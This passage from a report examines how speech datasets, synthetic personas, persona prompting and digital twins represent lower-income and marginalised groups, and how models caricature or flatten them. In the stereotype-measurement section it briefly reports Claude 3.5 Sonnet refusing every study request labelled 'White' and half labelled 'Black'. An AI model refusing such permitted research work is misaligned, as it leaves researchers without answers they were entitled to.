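It also looks too optimistic for languages that already have a lot of data. Each of the three doublings in the table cut the error rate by only 10% to 12%. If that continued, halving the errors would take 40 to 100 times as much speech. Someone who can pay for 1,000 hours will therefore probably do more good by collecting 200 hours in each of five languages than by collecting all 1,000 in one.

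The same reasoning may apply to groups within a language. If people with little schooling have a distinctive accent or vocabulary, the first hundred hours of their speech could improve the model more than another hundred from speakers it already recognizes well. CLEAR Global similarly advises that new data should widen the range of speech covered rather than add to varieties that are already dominant. None of these experiments tested this, which would have required knowing who the speakers were.

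Careful transcription matters as much as quantity. The Kikuyu data had missing transcripts, letters encoded in two ways and unexplained tags, and adding more of it improved the model slowly or not at all. The Fulani data had similar faults. The Zulu data was better, and CLEAR Global attributes Zulu's higher error rate to the language's more complicated sounds. For Kikuyu, paying someone to correct the existing transcripts might have helped more than paying for new recordings.

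The good results also come from favourable conditions. In the Kinyarwanda recordings, one person speaks at a time, mostly with clear sound and no background noise. A farmer calling an advice line from a busy market would probably get a less accurate transcript.

### Understanding people without sharing their values

All these measurements concern how well a model handles a language, and none shows a change in the opinions or priorities it expresses. When a Quechua speaker asks a chatbot a question aloud, a better speech recogniser is more likely to transcribe the question correctly, but the answer still comes from a language model trained mostly on other people's text and ratings.

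Much of the new data wouldn't change that answer even if developers added it to the pretraining corpus, because the contributors had little say over the subject. WAXAL's speakers described pictures, which shows how people talk but reveals little about what they want or worry about. Masakhane's translators translated news stories. Awal's volunteers could type in their own sentences, but the site also supplied sentences from openly licensed texts. Translating a Catalan sentence teaches a model how to express it in Tamazight, but the content still comes from the Catalan writer.

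The Puno recordings are more promising in this respect because people answered questions about farming and health in their own words. But so far, Huaman and colleagues have used the answers only to train models to transcribe speech.

Data like Aya's could have a more direct effect, because contributors write the answers that a model learns to imitate. To test this, a developer could train two copies of a model, one with the new answers and one without, and ask both for advice on problems such as debt or a sick parent. People from the community could then say which advice they preferred. The developer would also need to know who wrote the training answers. If they came mainly from people who are comfortable writing, as Awal's translations did, the model might learn to answer a farm labourer in the labourer's own language but with the advice a teacher would give.

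## How are synthetic personas made, and can they fill the gaps?

Awal attracted only 66 contributors in 18 months. Developers who use synthetic personas don't have to recruit contributors, because a language model invents people and writes what they might ask or say. One of the two best-known methods bases its personas on web pages, and the other uses official statistics.

### Personas from web pages

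*Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas* (Ge, Chan and colleagues, 2024) introduced Persona Hub, a collection of about a billion personas from the Chinese company Tencent. The team showed a language model web pages and asked it who would be likely to read, write, like or dislike each one. For a guide to giving children injections, for example, the model described a paediatric nurse. The pages came from RedPajama-v2, the lightly filtered corpus that *Data Caricatures* also examined. Most personas are only a sentence or two long.

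The team realised that this would miss people who seldom appear on the web, such as children and beggars, so they asked the model who might have a close relationship with each existing persona. The nurse led to a sick child, and a shelter worker led to a beggar. After repeating this step six times and removing near-duplicates, they had 1,015,863,523 personas.

Developers create training data by adding a persona to a request they give a model. When one team asked a model for a maths problem to suit a removal driver, it wrote one about whether a truck would need to refuel on a three-stop delivery. When they asked what the driver might want from a chatbot, it suggested instructions for moving a grand piano out of a third-floor apartment.

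This does produce variety. Even when two personas were very similar (0.9 on a scale where 1 means identical), the maths problems written for them were less alike, mostly scoring between 0.6 and 0.75. Ge and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2-7B, on 1.07 million such problems, and it scored 64.9% on a standard maths test, compared with about 50% for the version tuned by Qwen's own developers. But GPT-4o, a much stronger model, wrote the solutions, so the result doesn't show how much the personas contributed.

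Persona Hub has no target population, so the web's skew carries over into it. Removing near-duplicates then changes the mix in unplanned ways. If 10,000 pages yield nearly the same supermarket cashier, deduplication leaves only one, while 10,000 mathematicians with different specialities could all remain. In 2025 the team also released 370 million personas with "extraordinary expertise and skills". These may help generate hard problems, but they would worsen a socioeconomic skew.

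### Personas from census tables

The chipmaker NVIDIA also trains language models, called Nemotron, and publishes a collection of synthetic personas called Nemotron-Personas. A program sets the basic facts about each person before a language model writes anything. NVIDIA's *Designing Nemotron-Personas* describes four stages, illustrated here with an invented person named Donna.

The first stage gives Donna a personality. The program draws a score for each of five traits from a bell curve with an average of 50, then replaces each score with a label and a stock description. If Donna gets 41 for openness, which counts as low, the program writes in her profile that she prefers structure and predictability.

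In the second stage, a probabilistic graphical model (a set of linked probability tables) draws the persona's age, sex, marital status, education, occupation and home. The tables come mostly from census data, and linking them prevents impossible combinations such as a three-year-old surgeon. Suppose the model makes Donna a 58-year-old widow in Toledo, Ohio, who left school without a diploma and cleans hotel rooms.

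A language model takes over in the third stage and writes about Donna's background, skills, ambitions and hobbies. It might write that she bakes for her church and hopes to become a supervisor. In the fourth stage, it writes nine short descriptions of her, covering areas such as work, money, health, travel and food. In the one on money, she might keep cash for bills in labelled envelopes.

A developer can now ask a model to generate a request that Donna might make, such as a request for a three-sentence message that asks her manager to swap a Sunday shift and doesn't use the word "sorry". A model then writes the message, and a program checks that it has three sentences and doesn't contain "sorry". If the message passes, it becomes a training example together with the request.

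Donna's low income is an inference from her job and schooling, because the open US dataset doesn't record income. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas-USA* (2025) mentions income bands in an extended version, but *Nemotron Personas (en_US)* (2025), NVIDIA's catalogue page for an edition with "Extended" in its name, lists no such field. Income could be included, since the method in *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) draws annual income, education and occupation from census data. Without it, the model has to describe Donna's spending and saving with no figure for what she earns.

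NVIDIA's published prompt for the fourth stage also omits Donna's occupation, education and address. It supplies her age, her personality and the text from the third stage, so her job can affect her attitude to money only if that text mentions it. Every adult persona also gets a description of their saving, investment and travel habits, which suits people with money to spare better than it suits Donna.

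The probability tables simplify matters too. They assume that once a person's education, age and sex are known, their postcode reveals nothing more about their job:

$$P(\text{job} \mid \text{education, age, sex, postcode}) = P(\text{job} \mid \text{education, age, sex})$$

A woman with Donna's age and education is therefore as likely to be a farm worker in central Chicago as in a farming county. This removes much of the effect of local job markets, a serious loss in a dataset meant to reflect people's circumstances. NVIDIA acknowledges the assumption and attributes it to limited data and the need to keep the model manageable. *PERSONA* (2024), an earlier project, ran into a similar problem because standard US census data has little information on combinations of attributes. Outsiders can at least inspect a published persona set, and an audit has examined NVIDIA's Korean one.

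Advertised totals can also overstate how many invented people a dataset contains. The six million personas in the open US dataset describe one million people, each in six ways.

### What models invent without a census

NVIDIA is right that a language model shouldn't choose the population by itself. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave five models 826 sets of answers to a personality questionnaire and asked them to describe the person behind each set. The questionnaire doesn't cover race or politics, so the models had to fill these in. The table shows averages over ten runs.

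| Model | Women (%) | White (%) | Black (%) | Conservative (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 90.8 | 88.6 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 25.7 | 99.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.8 | 62.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 32.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.0 | 99.1 | 0.0 | 42.9 |

The personas' average age was between 28 and 32, and most lived in big American cities. They typically worked in fields such as finance, engineering, design and research. Amidei and colleagues call these highly educated fields, but their list also includes health and social care, which covers many low-paid jobs. They recorded neither income nor education, so occupation is the only evidence of the personas' class.

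These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. GPT-4o generated the questionnaire answers in an earlier study by imitating a group whose average age was about 19, so the personas' youth is not surprising. But nothing in the answers explains why four of the five models created almost no Black personas.

The researchers then altered the answers to give the highest possible score for psychoticism, a trait associated with aggression and antisocial behaviour. The share of personas who were non-binary rose from 29% to 89% for GPT-4o and from 3% to 97% for Claude. The researchers know of no evidence linking psychoticism to being non-binary in real people.

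A census-based sampler prevents this only for the attributes it controls. The rest of the profile, including Donna's ambitions and her envelopes of cash, is still guesswork based on a stereotype or a pattern in the training text. Such guesses can turn into caricature when a model is used to represent a whole group.

### The limits of matching a census

Let *a* be a combination of attributes, such as Donna's age, job and schooling, and *t* a piece of text. With census-based personas, the probability that the synthetic data contains *t* is

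$$p_{\text{synthetic}}(t) = \sum_a p_{\text{census}}(a) \times p_{\text{model}}(t \mid a)$$

Sampling personas from census data corrects how often each kind of person appears, but what the model writes for each persona still depends on the skewed text it learned from. Census-based personas are therefore a form of reweighting, applied to a model's output instead of a corpus.

Synthetic personas also share reweighting's main weakness. A developer can generate a million personas of hotel cleaners, but all of them will draw on what the model already learned about hotel cleaners, much of which probably came from text by journalists, employers and novelists. Persona Hub's beggar is even further from any real person, because the model derived that persona from a shelter worker it had also invented.

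Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues found that models are also worse at imitating writers of lower socioeconomic status. Donna's requests may therefore read like those of someone with more schooling.

Quality checks can then undo some of the sampler's balancing. Greco, Mulepati and colleagues (2026) warn in *NeMo Data Designer*, a paper by NVIDIA's own staff, that filtering can remove rare or dialect-specific examples and skew an initially balanced dataset. Suppose 30% of the requests come from personas without a degree, and the checks accept half of these but 80% of the others. Personas without a degree then account for 21% of the accepted requests.

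Personas can still be useful when a model's training data covers a subject well enough for it to help but includes few examples of a particular kind of request. The data may contain plenty about shift work but few examples of someone asking to change a shift. Donna's request supplies such an example, but the developer can't learn from it what hotel cleaners actually ask for or whether they would like the answer.

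### Where developers use personas, and what they have measured

NVIDIA uses its personas throughout the later stages of training Nemotron models. In simulated conversations, one model plays a user with a given persona while another plays an assistant that can use software tools. NVIDIA also uses personas to vary the settings of logic problems and the wording of requests that a model should refuse. It sometimes makes very long training documents by joining many profiles together.

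Other developers have adopted them too. According to Greco and colleagues, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) used the US personas to generate about 220,000 instruction records for each Olmo 3 Think training mixture. Olmo 3 is a family of open models, and the Think versions reason at length before answering. These records may also have influenced the ordinary chat version, because Ai2 began training it from a Think model (*Olmo 3*, 2025).

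The results that Greco and colleagues report are about skill and safety. The Japanese company NTT DATA used personas to expand 450 legal examples into more than 138,000, and its model's accuracy on legal questions rose from 15.3% to 79.3%. The closest result to one for a particular group is from a test in which invented elderly Japanese users tried to provoke unsafe answers. After safety training, successful attempts fell from 6 in 100 to none, but this is weak evidence of how well the model serves real elderly people.

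Greco and colleagues also write that grounding personas in a census reduces skew. The sampler could reproduce the age distribution of the US population and how education varies by place and sex, while a language model working alone could do neither. This evidence is about the personas, not the models trained on them.

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether training on these personas reduces a model's socioeconomic or demographic skew. Ai2 releases its training data, so an outside team could retrain Olmo without the 220,000 records and compare the two models.

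Persona researchers generally pay little attention to class. *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 papers from leading AI conferences. Gender appeared in 25 of them, education in 14 and economic status in 5. Only 35% discussed whether their personas were representative, and 27 papers (43%) aimed at an undifferentiated "general population". Readers can't check whether personas match that population without knowing whether it means Americans, chatbot users or everyone alive.

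### The case for invented people

Defenders of synthetic personas have a good argument on cost, since a persona needs no recruitment or wages and developers can reuse it in as many projects as they like. Personas also add variety that a model doesn't produce on its own. NVIDIA points out that a model asked for 10,000 customer questions will mostly write versions of the same few.

Privacy is another advantage. NVIDIA builds its US personas from aggregate statistics, so no profile corresponds to a living person. Greco and colleagues caution that not all synthetic data protects privacy, since a model that works from real records can leak details from them.

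Personas can also represent people whom a survey would miss. A combination of attributes that occurs in one adult in 50,000 should appear about 20 times among a million profiles, while a study the size of PRISM, with 1,500 participants, would probably include nobody with that combination. But the model's training data probably contains very little writing by such people, and the sampler relies most on its assumptions when there are few real cases to count. Including a profile of such a person therefore doesn't show that the data contains their views.

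Some users of the personas respect this distinction. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) describes an assistant that learned from the simulated daily lives of 1,000 Nemotron personas. The researchers used the personas' education and occupation to shape their routines, but explicitly not as evidence of their preferences. Those preferences came from the simulation, so they are still a model's guesses.

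### Basing personas on real people's posts

A developer can restore real testimony to synthetic personas by basing each one on something a person wrote. Rahimzadeh, Moosavi Monazzah and colleagues (2025) did this in *SYNTHIA*, using public posts from the social network Bluesky. They randomly sampled about 3,000 users who had between 100 and 1,000 posts over two years, and removed names and contact details. A language model then turned each user's posts into a first-person life story.

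To test the stories, the team had models play each persona and answer questions from two Pew surveys of American adults. They first matched the personas to real respondents on attributes such as age and income. They then measured how far the models' answers would have to shift along the response scale to match the real ones, so a score of 0 would mean a perfect match. For comparison, they ran the same test on Anthology, an earlier collection of life stories that a model wrote without any real source.

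Synthia and Anthology scored about the same on one survey, at 0.35. On the other, Synthia did better, with 0.38 to Anthology's 0.43. Real respondents compared with one another scored 0.06 and 0.08, so both collections were much further from real opinion than from each other.

Synthia's errors were also slightly more even across income groups. The difference in error between the best- and worst-simulated groups was 0.25, compared with 0.28 for Anthology. The Bluesky users didn't report their incomes, however. A model guessed them from the life stories, so it may have classed some well-paid people as low-income, for example because they complained about rent.

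The clearest improvement was in consistency. An AI judge found contradictions in 18% of Synthia's stories and 63% of Anthology's. The judge agreed with human annotators only 69% of the time, but the difference is large enough to be convincing. But even when the model had more than 200 posts to work from, about a quarter of the claims in a story had no support in those posts.

Personas based on posts also underrepresent people who rarely write online. Rahimzadeh and colleagues excluded people with fewer than 100 posts because their stories came out too short or included invented details, and they acknowledge that a new platform's early users may not be typical. If someone like Donna seldom posts, she would be missing from this collection, as she is from the web. Using real people's posts also offers less privacy than inventing people entirely.

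*MatrAIx* (2026) combines the two approaches on a much larger scale. It has 8.3 billion persona records, some sampled from statistics and others drawn from biographies, reviews, surveys and self-descriptions given with consent. Its simulated people correctly showed or withheld an assigned behaviour in 91.5% of 400 controlled trials. This score measures how well a model follows a profile, so a model could score 100% even if the profiles didn't resemble real people.

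## Why do models asked to speak for a group produce caricatures?

Census data can be used to assign a synthetic persona, Donna, a job as a hotel cleaner, but a language model still has to write her words. The model may write lines that fit the stereotype of a hotel cleaner but don't sound like any particular person. A caricature is output that exaggerates what distinguishes a group and loses the differences among its members. Most experiments on caricature cover race, gender, age or politics, and the one that covers class relied on guesses about which writers were poor.

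### How to score a caricature

*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) splits caricature into two parts that a program can measure. The first is individuation, where the output differs recognisably from what the model writes for an unspecified person. The second is exaggeration, where the group's distinguishing features crowd out the topic. Individuation alone isn't a fault, since hotel cleaners may well see sick pay differently from other people. Text that gets a group completely wrong isn't a caricature, because a caricature has to resemble the group in some way.

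Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model caricatures hotel cleaners when it writes about health. The developer has the model write 100 forum comments on the topic as "a hotel cleaner" and 100 as "a person", then trains a simple classifier on 80% of the comments to tell the two kinds apart. The classifier's accuracy on the remaining 20% is the individuation score. A score of 50% is no better than chance, which means the comments can't be a caricature.

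Exaggeration needs one more set of comments, by hotel cleaners with no subject given. The method finds the words that separate this set from the ordinary person's comments on health, perhaps "shift" and "rooms" on one side and "diet" and "sleep" on the other. A program turns each word into a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context. Subtracting the average of the health words from the average of the cleaner words gives a direction, *V*, that runs from the topic towards the persona. If *c* is the average similarity of a set of comments to *V*, the score is

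$$\text{exaggeration} = \frac{c(\text{cleaner on health}) - c(\text{person on health})}{c(\text{cleaner, no topic}) - c(\text{person on health})}$$

If the similarities are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5 respectively, the score is 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. A score of 0 means the cleaner writes about health as anyone would, and a score of 1 means the cleaner writes as if nobody had mentioned health.

Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 with 15 personas, including a neutral "person" and others defined by race, gender, age or politics. A classifier distinguished every group's simulated forum posts from the neutral person's more accurately than chance, though its accuracy was lowest for "woman" and "man". In simulated interviews, its accuracy was above 95% for every persona. The forum posts exaggerated nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas the most.

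Exaggeration was also greatest on broad, uncontroversial topics such as health, relationships, and finance and business, and much lower on narrow ones. When the team tried five levels of detail on health, exaggeration fell as the topic became more specific. If class personas behave the same way, asking for Donna's thoughts on money will probably produce more caricature than asking whether she should pay off a store card before fixing her car.

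A low exaggeration score doesn't prove that a model avoids caricature, though. When GPT-4 wrote as a woman and was given no topic, it wrote about things like being pleased with a new vacuum cleaner, yet the "woman" persona scored low on exaggeration. The method also compares a model's output only with other output from the same model, so it can show that GPT-4's cleaner persona talks about cleaning unusually often for GPT-4, but finding out how real cleaners talk requires asking them.

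### Flattering stereotypes

In an earlier study, *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." and collected 2,700 self-descriptions covering five ethnic groups and three genders. For Black and White personas, they could compare these with answers to the same kind of prompt from people recruited through Prolific.

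The team counted words from published lists of American stereotypes about Black and White people. The models' descriptions contained more of these words than the human-written ones, but people used a wider range of them. The models used only those that sound neutral or complimentary, such as "tall" and "athletic". The lists also include "poor", "uneducated", "lazy" and "violent", none of which appeared in any generated description.

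Word lists miss a lot, and GPT-3.5 oddly used more of the Black stereotype words for White personas than for Black ones. The team therefore also looked for words that set each group apart from the models' White and male personas. One of GPT-4's White male personas remarks that his skin reddens in the sun. An Asian woman has almond-shaped eyes that seem to hold her ancestors' secrets. "Strength" and "resilience" appeared most often for Black women, and the team notes that critics object to talk of resilience as an answer to poverty because it praises people for coping with conditions that ought to change.

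*Marked Personas* didn't test class, but its results suggest what a class caricature might look like. A developer who searches generated text for insults about poor people may find none. A hotel cleaner persona will be hard-working, warm and proud of her family, but she may never mention being short of money, one of the subjects the developer most needed her to discuss.

### The group as outsiders see it

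Such portraits could come from the way other people write about a group. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) tested this with 3,200 Americans recruited through Prolific. Some answered questions as themselves. Others answered as they imagined a member of a different group would. For example, a sighted person wrote as someone with impaired vision. The researchers put the same questions to four models from 2023, including GPT-4, and checked which set of human answers the models' text resembled more. The study covered 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability, with 100 answers from each source to each question.

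The study used six measures of similarity on each of the four models, which gave 24 comparisons per question. When the question was what it is like to be a member of the group in America today, the models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 of the 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for nonbinary people. On two political questions, which gave 48 comparisons in total, this was true in 15 for White people, 27 for people with impaired vision and 32 for nonbinary people. The models' answers for women and members of Generation Z were also closer to outsiders' imitations in a little over half of the comparisons on the political questions.

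When asked to discuss immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border. A blind person's view on immigration might have nothing to do with blindness, but someone pretending to be blind feels obliged to mention it.

Most of the 16 identities didn't show the effect consistently, and it disappeared when models judged whether a message was offensive, because the label barely changed their answers. So a developer who uses personas as artificial raters may get little caricature, but also little of the difference in judgement that the personas were meant to supply.

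Flattening was much more consistent. On all the questions and nearly every measure of variety, the four models' answers varied less than people's did. The researchers also sorted each answer into one of five categories, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically used only three of the five in 100 attempts. When asked about life as a nonbinary person, the models repeatedly mentioned people ignoring their pronouns. The human participants disagreed about pronouns, and one used both "he" and "they".

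### When the prompt names a class

Bassignana and colleagues ran the experiment on class in their 2026 study of writing style. Datasets seldom record socioeconomic status, so the researchers sorted writers into a lower and an upper group by topic. The lower group's text came from Reddit forums such as r/povertyfinance, r/Frugal and r/poor, and from captions of YouTube videos about food banks, evictions and life on the minimum wage. The upper group's text came from forums and videos about golf, sailing, opera, polo and similar pursuits, plus a few forums on managing wealth.

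To exclude casual visitors, they kept only Reddit users who had been active at least ten times and in at least three of the group's forums, and took one post from each user. They kept only YouTube videos with titles in the first person. That left 3,677 posts and 1,094 video captions.

The researchers then gave the first 25 words of each text to four models, GPT-5, Gemma 3, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3, and asked them to finish it. One prompt asked only for a completion. Another told the model to match the style, tone and diction of the opening, and a third added that the writer came from a lower or upper socioeconomic status. The researchers compared the completions with what the writers wrote next, using 94 measures of style. These included the rates of pronouns, contractions and relative clauses, average word length, and how concrete the vocabulary was.

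Thirty-one of the measures differed significantly between the two groups of real Reddit posts. Telling a model to match the style had little effect on its output, but naming the class had a large one.

| Feature | Real Reddit posts | Models' completions |
|---|---|---|
| Average word length | Longer in the upper group | About equal without the class; with it, all four models made a bigger gap than the real one |
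| Determiners, such as "the" | More in the upper group | Right direction; naming the class widened the gap |
| Verbs, pronouns and some adverbs | More in the lower group | Right direction; naming the class widened the gap |
| Words used only once in a text | More in the lower group | No clear difference without the class; with it, Mistral and Qwen reversed the gap |
| Length of the text | Longer in the lower group | Mistral and Qwen reversed the gap, especially with the class named |

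The word-length result is a caricature in the sense of *CoMPosT*, because the models exaggerated a real difference. The reversals are a different kind of failure, since a model that writes short posts for poorer people gets the direction of the difference wrong. It may associate less schooling with having less to say. In the same researchers' earlier survey, lower-class users also wrote longer prompts than upper-class ones, so the reversal is more likely to be a real mistake.

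On YouTube, where the text is speech, the models also got the use of contractions wrong for both groups.

The evidence that models imitate better-off writers more successfully is much weaker. It comes from a follow-up with Gemma alone that varied the length of the opening from 20 to 80 words. Longer openings helped very little overall, and Gemma came closer to the upper group's style than to the lower group's only at 80 words.

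### Frugality and golf as signs of class

All of this depends on whether the two groups of writers differ in class. Someone who posts on r/Frugal may be a well-paid engineer saving to retire at 40, and the upper group's forums cover hunting, shooting and literature, which people of modest means also enjoy. Bassignana and colleagues acknowledge that they used proxies for class and left out the middle class.

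The researchers checked their groups with seven standard formulas for reading difficulty, because earlier research had linked harder text to higher income. On Reddit, the upper group's text scored as significantly harder on six of the seven, but the differences were tiny. On a formula that estimates the American school grade needed to follow a text, the lower group scored 7.04 and the upper 7.18. On YouTube, only one formula showed a significant difference, and the upper group's speech scored as slightly easier. The formulas were designed for writing, so the YouTube result may mean little, but that still leaves little to confirm the YouTube speakers' class.

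Putting writers in the wrong group would make the models look worse than they are. If better-off people's words are really 0.2 letters longer on average, but 30% of the writers in each group belong in the other, the measured gap shrinks to 0.08 letters. A model that produces a gap of 0.15 would then seem to exaggerate the difference when it actually understates it. Such errors can't explain the reversals so easily, because more than half of the writers would have to be in the wrong group.

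Subject matter could still explain some of these differences. The researchers' argument that measures of style don't depend on topic is doubtful, because a person asking strangers how to cope with an eviction has to explain the circumstances in the first person and at some length, whereas a question about golf clubs can be short. The same problem arose when a classifier took rap lyrics for everyday African American Language. A fairer test would ask people about their income and education, then have both groups write about the same things.

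### Where the caricature comes from

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson trace the outsider's view to the training text. Web pages rarely state who wrote them, so a model seldom gets to connect a hotel cleaner's writing with the fact that a hotel cleaner wrote it. It learns what goes with the words "hotel cleaner" from pages that contain those words. If members of the group wrote a share λ of those pages, then the text a model associates with the label is a mixture:

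$$p(\text{text} \mid \text{label}) = \lambda\, p_{\text{members}}(\text{text}) + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{outsiders}}(\text{text})$$

With λ at 0.2, outsiders supply four-fifths of what the model associates with the group's label. The members' share is also not typical of what they write, since people tend to mention their job or disability when it is relevant to what they are saying. A hotel cleaner's recipe or football comment probably doesn't mention hotels.

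This would explain the surprising result for White people, who seldom mention their own race, so much of the text that mentions it comes from others. The same may be true of rich people and their wealth. Bassignana and colleagues cite research showing that rich people rarely discuss it, which is why the team had to look for them on golf and sailing forums. Poor people do write about being poor, on r/povertyfinance for example, so outsiders may write a smaller share of the text about poverty. Nobody has measured λ for any of these groups, so the explanation remains a plausible guess.

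A label also gives a model very little information. "Hotel cleaner" covers students, grandmothers and former accountants who have just emigrated, but a model given only the job will default to the traits usually associated with it. This fits the finding that broad topics produce more caricature, because a vague question adds no further detail.

For the loss of variety, Wang and colleagues blame the way models learn to predict text, which they say rewards the likeliest answer. That can't be quite right. The usual training objective penalises a model by

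$$-\sum_x p(x)\,\log q(x)$$

where *p* is how often each continuation *x* occurs in the data and *q* is the probability the model gives it. The penalty is smallest when *q* equals *p*. If 60% of a group say yes and 40% say no, the best possible model says yes 60% of the time. A model that always said yes would incur an enormous penalty. So this kind of training should preserve minority views, provided that the model can tell which text comes from the group.

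Later training is a more likely cause. Raters reward answers that most people find acceptable, and the two GPT models, which had gone through a lot of this training, gave answers that were among the least varied. But it can't be the only cause, because the study included a model whose makers had removed moralising answers from its training data, and that model's answers also varied less than people's. Developers can also reduce variety through a setting called temperature. Values below 1 make likely words even more likely, so at 0.7 a 90% to 10% split between two words becomes 96% to 4%. Wang and colleagues left it at 1, so a low temperature can't explain their results.

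### Names instead of labels

*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) reviewed prompts from 47 papers and found that they differed mainly in how they assigned the role and how they signalled the group. It treats both as choices that could change the answers. A name is a simple alternative to a group label, since names appear beside people's own writing far more often than labels do.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson replaced labels such as "Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre. Answers for Black men and women usually moved part of the way toward what members of those groups had written, though Llama 2's answers for Black men were an exception. Names helped less for White people.

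In a larger comparison, *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025) asked four models from 2024 to describe people and state whether each was lower, middle or upper class. Each prompt indicated the person's group with either a label for gender, race or generation or a typical name. A stereotype score measured how much the mix of classes a model assigned varied between groups, with 0 meaning no difference. A deviation score counted how many of the resulting percentages differed significantly from American statistics.

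| Model | Stereotype score, label | Stereotype score, name | Deviation, label (%) | Deviation, name (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.573 | 0.088 | 86 | 81 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.078 | 0.067 | 92 | 58 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.061 | 0.041 | 97 | 94 |
| Command R+ | 0.162 | 0.036 | 86 | 78 |

Using names instead of group labels lowered the stereotype score for every model, and also lowered it for religion, politics and sexual orientation. Claude's large drop is hard to interpret because it refused every request that used the label "White" and half of those that used "Black". The clearest example of a label's effect is GPT-4o mini, which made every baby boomer middle class when the prompt stated the generation, but only 66% of them when the prompt gave a typical boomer's name.

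A low stereotype score isn't always a good sign, because a model that ignored the name completely would score 0. On politics, GPT-4o mini scored 0.007 with names because it made nearly everyone a liberal.

Names can also introduce traits that nobody asked for. The researchers took the most ethnically distinctive baby names from New York City records, and each of the four models portrayed between 72% and 82% of the people with "White" names as Jewish. The method has a more basic limit for class, because no first name reliably indicates that someone cleans hotel rooms. A developer would have to use job and neighbourhood instead, which means going back to labels.

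### More detail about each person

When Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson raised GPT-4's temperature to make its answers more varied, the model produced gibberish at 1.4, and its answers still varied less in meaning than people's did. They also gave models short profiles written by crowd workers, with personal details such as a cat named George and a favourite meal of chicken and rice. On three of the four models, these profiles produced a wider range of answers than labels for race, gender or age. The profiles cost almost nothing, but they add variety without representing anyone in particular.

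Researchers build "digital twins" to represent real people by giving a model some of one person's answers and having it predict the rest. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes an experiment that scored twins against how consistently people repeated their own answers two weeks later. A score of 1 meant that a twin matched a person's answers as well as the person did. On a general survey of American attitudes, twins given only a person's demographics scored 0.74. Twins based on an interview scored 0.83, and adding survey answers raised this to 0.86.

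So interviews close about a third of the gap, but they require interviewing everyone. More than 2,000 people each answered over 500 questions for *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a public dataset for building twins. A developer who can recruit that many people on low incomes could also ask them directly what they want from a chatbot.

Detail doesn't necessarily capture class background, either. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), the twins ranked people's support for redistributing income fairly well, with a correlation of 0.62 between predicted and real answers. For the father's level of schooling, the correlation was 0.13, and the twins' answers varied much less than the real ones. A model can't reasonably be expected to know this about a stranger, but the narrow range shows that it filled the gap with a typical father, much as it would describe a typical hotel cleaner when asked to speak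 for one.

### Training on a group's own words

If outsiders' text is the problem, a developer can train a model further on text that members wrote. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) tested this with OpinionGPT, a version of Microsoft's small Phi-3 model. OpinionGPT has a separate add-on for each group, trained on answers from Reddit forums such as r/AskAGerman, where people put questions to members of that group. The study compared ten of these add-ons with the ordinary model prompted to answer as a member of the same group. The groups were based on gender, age, region or politics, and none on class.

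Both versions answered each of 193 questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll, 500 times. For eight of the ten groups, the trained version's answers came closer to the real ones. Prompting made the answers less varied than those of the model with no persona, and often reduced them to a single stereotypical reply. The trained version, by contrast, often showed more disagreement within a group than really exists.

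The researchers then checked whether the models reproduced the relationships between answers to different questions. In the real survey, for example, groups that care more about religion might also care more about obedience. For each pair of questions, the researchers calculated how strongly the ten groups' average answers rose and fell together.

| Comparison with the real pattern (1 = identical) | Between questions | Between broad topics |
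|---|---|---|
| Trained on the group's text | 0.090 | −0.018 |
| Prompted with a persona | 0.158 | 0.240 |
| Real answers, randomly shuffled | −0.004 | 0.001 |
| One half of the real respondents against the other | 0.999 | 0.997 |

Prompting did better here, but both methods were close to useless. On a second measure, which also counts the strength of each link, the trained version did slightly better on links between questions and worse on links between topics. Williams and colleagues suggest that training a separate add-on for each group lets the add-ons diverge, while a prompted model uses the same picture of the world for every group. The test covered only ten groups and one small model, so the ranking of the two methods could easily change, but both were too far from the real pattern for the small sample to explain the gap.

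These links matter for giving advice. A model might correctly learn what percentage of people on low incomes worry about debt and what percentage distrust banks, without learning that these are often the same people. It would then recommend a bank loan to someone who would never take one.

Training also requires access to the model's parameters and a supply of the group's own writing. For lower-income people, the closest available source is the collection Bassignana and colleagues assembled from forums about poverty and thrift. A model trained on it would learn how people write when they ask strangers for help with money, and might write that way about every other subject.

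## When is participation only token?

Instead of guessing what hotel cleaners would say, a developer can ask them to help build the model. Their participation is token if they have no power to change the outcome. The standard account of token participation comes from American anti-poverty programmes of the 1960s.

### Arnstein's ladder

In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) ranked the ways officials involved poor residents. Her ladder has eight rungs, ordered by how much power the residents gained. She had been chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, a federal programme for run-down urban areas.

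| Rungs | Arnstein's term | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Manipulation, 2 Therapy | Non-participation | Officials use meetings to win support or to "cure" residents |
| 3 Informing, 4 Consultation, 5 Placation | Tokenism | Residents hear, speak or advise, and officials decide |
| 6 Partnership, 7 Delegated power, 8 Citizen control | Citizen power | Residents negotiate, hold most of the votes or run the programme |

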